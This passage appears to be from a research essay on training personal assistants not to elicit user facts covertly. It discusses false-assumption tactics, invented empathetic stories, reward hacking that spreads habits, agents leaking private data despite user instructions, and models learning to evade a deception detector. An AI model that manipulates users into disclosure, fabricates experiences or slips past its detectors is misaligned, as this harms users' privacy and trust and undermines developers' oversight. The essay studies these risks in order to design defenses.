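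A reward that counts only the user's benefit removes the incentive to seek irrelevant facts, the facts for which covert tactics had their largest advantage. But the assistant gets the same reward for learning a relevant fact whether it asks for the fact openly or elicits it covertly. This matters when people find the fact embarrassing, such as debts that a budgeting assistant needs to know about.

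The changed reward can also favor a tactic close to stating a false assumption so that the user corrects it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant asks fewer questions when users can correct its answers, because corrections also give it information. "I've assumed you can pay for a gym, so tell me if that's wrong" openly invites a correction. "Cost isn't an issue for you" might get the same correction while hiding that it's a guess, so the developer needs a separate rule about how the assistant may elicit information.

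### Rules about method

One such rule penalizes the assistant whenever it claims a personal experience outside fiction or role-play. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) tested a broader version in *HumT DumT* by training a small model to prefer replies with a less human-like tone. People then compared the new model's replies with the original's on 500 prompts for which the new model sounded clearly less human. They preferred the new model's reply for 40% of the prompts and the original's for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. The new model's overall benchmark score rose, but its score for casual chat fell.

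Some raters missed the friendlier tone, while others disliked an AI pretending to care. In the researchers' data, a human-like tone usually came with warmth, so a penalty this broad removes some kindness along with the false claims. That could reduce personalization, since people seem to tell a warm listener more.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) recommend a narrower target in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*. They had three models answer people caring for relatives with dementia as a fellow caregiver would, and the models sometimes made up caregiving experience. They want such systems to keep the warmth, drop the false claims, and use real caregivers' stories with a clear source. The fitness assistant could then say "It must be hard to give up running" but not "I had to give it up too." It should lose little where a plain question would do, but it might get shorter answers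 about fears and moods, the kind of subject on which confiding chatbots have had some success.

A developer could also reward the assistant for giving its reason with each question. The reason has to be true, or training might produce convincing excuses. Suppose the assistant says it needs the user's income to make a recommendation. In simulation, the developer can change the income and see whether the recommendation changes. If it never does, the assistant shouldn't be rewarded for that reason.

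Nobody appears to have tested rewarding an assistant for giving true reasons for its questions. One risk is that habits a reward favors can spread to most replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counseling model on a reward based on psychologists' preferences. Without penalties, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. An assistant rewarded for giving reasons might likewise attach a long explanation to every question, when one short reason is enough. Some users will decline to answer once they hear the reason, but if it is honest, the lost answers will mostly be ones that would not have helped much.

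### Practice users who refuse and lie

Developers could train assistants with simulated users who withhold facts or lie about them, as real people do. But an assistant could gain more reward by using covert tactics on guarded users, so developers should first change the original reward for knowing the user.

Rewarding good advice doesn't entirely solve this, because the assistant's reward still drops by 0.2 when a user refuses to discuss injuries. The assistant could recover the 0.2 by pressing the user or approaching the subject indirectly. One remedy is to give no credit for a fact that the assistant draws out after the user has declined to share it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' agent never asks again about an attribute the user has refused to discuss.

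If one user in ten refuses to discuss injuries, and those users get plans that score 0.6 instead of 0.8, the average score falls by 0.02. A user who changes their mind can still mention a knee injury, and the assistant should be free to use that information.

Users who lie are harder to design for. A lie leads to bad advice, so a reward for good advice encourages the assistant to ask in ways that get honest answers. The assistant may do that by explaining why it is asking, but it may also do it by winning the user's trust with a false story. The penalty for invented experience therefore matters more when users lie.

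### Profiles that users can see and edit

A developer could show users everything the assistant has recorded about them and reward the assistant only for the facts they keep. The assistant would then get no reward for a fact it obtained by a trick if the user deleted that fact.

People seem to want this control. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that they couldn't change what an assistant remembered or see how it used the information. They also worried about facts it had inferred. A plain list of facts would not fully address that worry, because users may not know where an entry came from. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a study of a companion agent, recommends separating what users said from how the system interpreted it. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) presents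 an interface that shows people each inference along with the messages that led to it.

To help users notice covert elicitation, the profile should also show what the assistant said just before each disclosure. A user who sees "Money is tight" next to the assistant's story about its own hard winter may recognize the tactic.

Users' edits to stored information also have to take effect. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems and found that one erased nothing users asked it to forget, because it could delete an entry only if given the exact text. Users who asked an agent what it remembered could also get incomplete or inaccurate answers. The paper recommends letting people manage the stored entries directly. *Transfiver* (2026) warns that old information may remain elsewhere in the system after an edit, and proposes that the user and the model work from the same record.

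Settings can fail in a similar way. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes agents that revealed information despite a user's instruction to keep it private, because they judged the disclosure appropriate to the task. Removing the model's access to a fact is safer than telling the model not to use it.

Some users will delete facts that would have helped them, such as an old injury, and will get worse advice as a result. More users will probably never open the profile. If the developer counts facts those users never reviewed as approved, the assistant will earn nearly as much reward from covert tactics as before. Counting only the facts that users confirm would avoid this, but would give the assistant much less to learn from.

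### The risk of training against a detector

The penalty for invented experience depends on a detector, usually another language model. Training reduces the number of replies that the detector flags. The assistant can avoid being flagged by giving up the tactic, or by getting the same information in a way the detector misses. Both reduce the penalty equally, but with the second the assistant still gets the information.

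*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models trained with a lie detector may become honest or may learn to deceive without being detected. Training was safest with an accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model.

Baldo and colleagues tried to keep up with new bad habits by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model checked a sample of replies for habits that the reward seemed to reinforce. The counseling model trained with these penalties finished with a higher score on an outside benchmark than one trained without them. But the most common habits persisted at a low rate, and the "Okay" habit kept spreading until a penalty targeted it specifically. A covert tactic that no penalty covered could spread in the same way.

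False alarms also do harm. If the detector mistakes sympathy for elicitation, the penalty will train the assistant to be cold, and users may tell it less of what it needs to know.

It is therefore safer to remove the incentive to pursue a fact than to rely on catching every way of pursuing it. If learning the user's income lowers the assistant's reward by 0.05 however it does so, a new tactic gains it nothing. For relevant facts, where the incentive remains, the developer should keep at least one test out of training, such as asking users afterwards what they think they revealed. If the detector flags fewer replies but users misjudge what they revealed as badly as before, the assistant has probably found another covert method. The developer can use the test result to decide whether to release the model, but adding it to the reward would give the assistant an incentive to defeat this test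 too.
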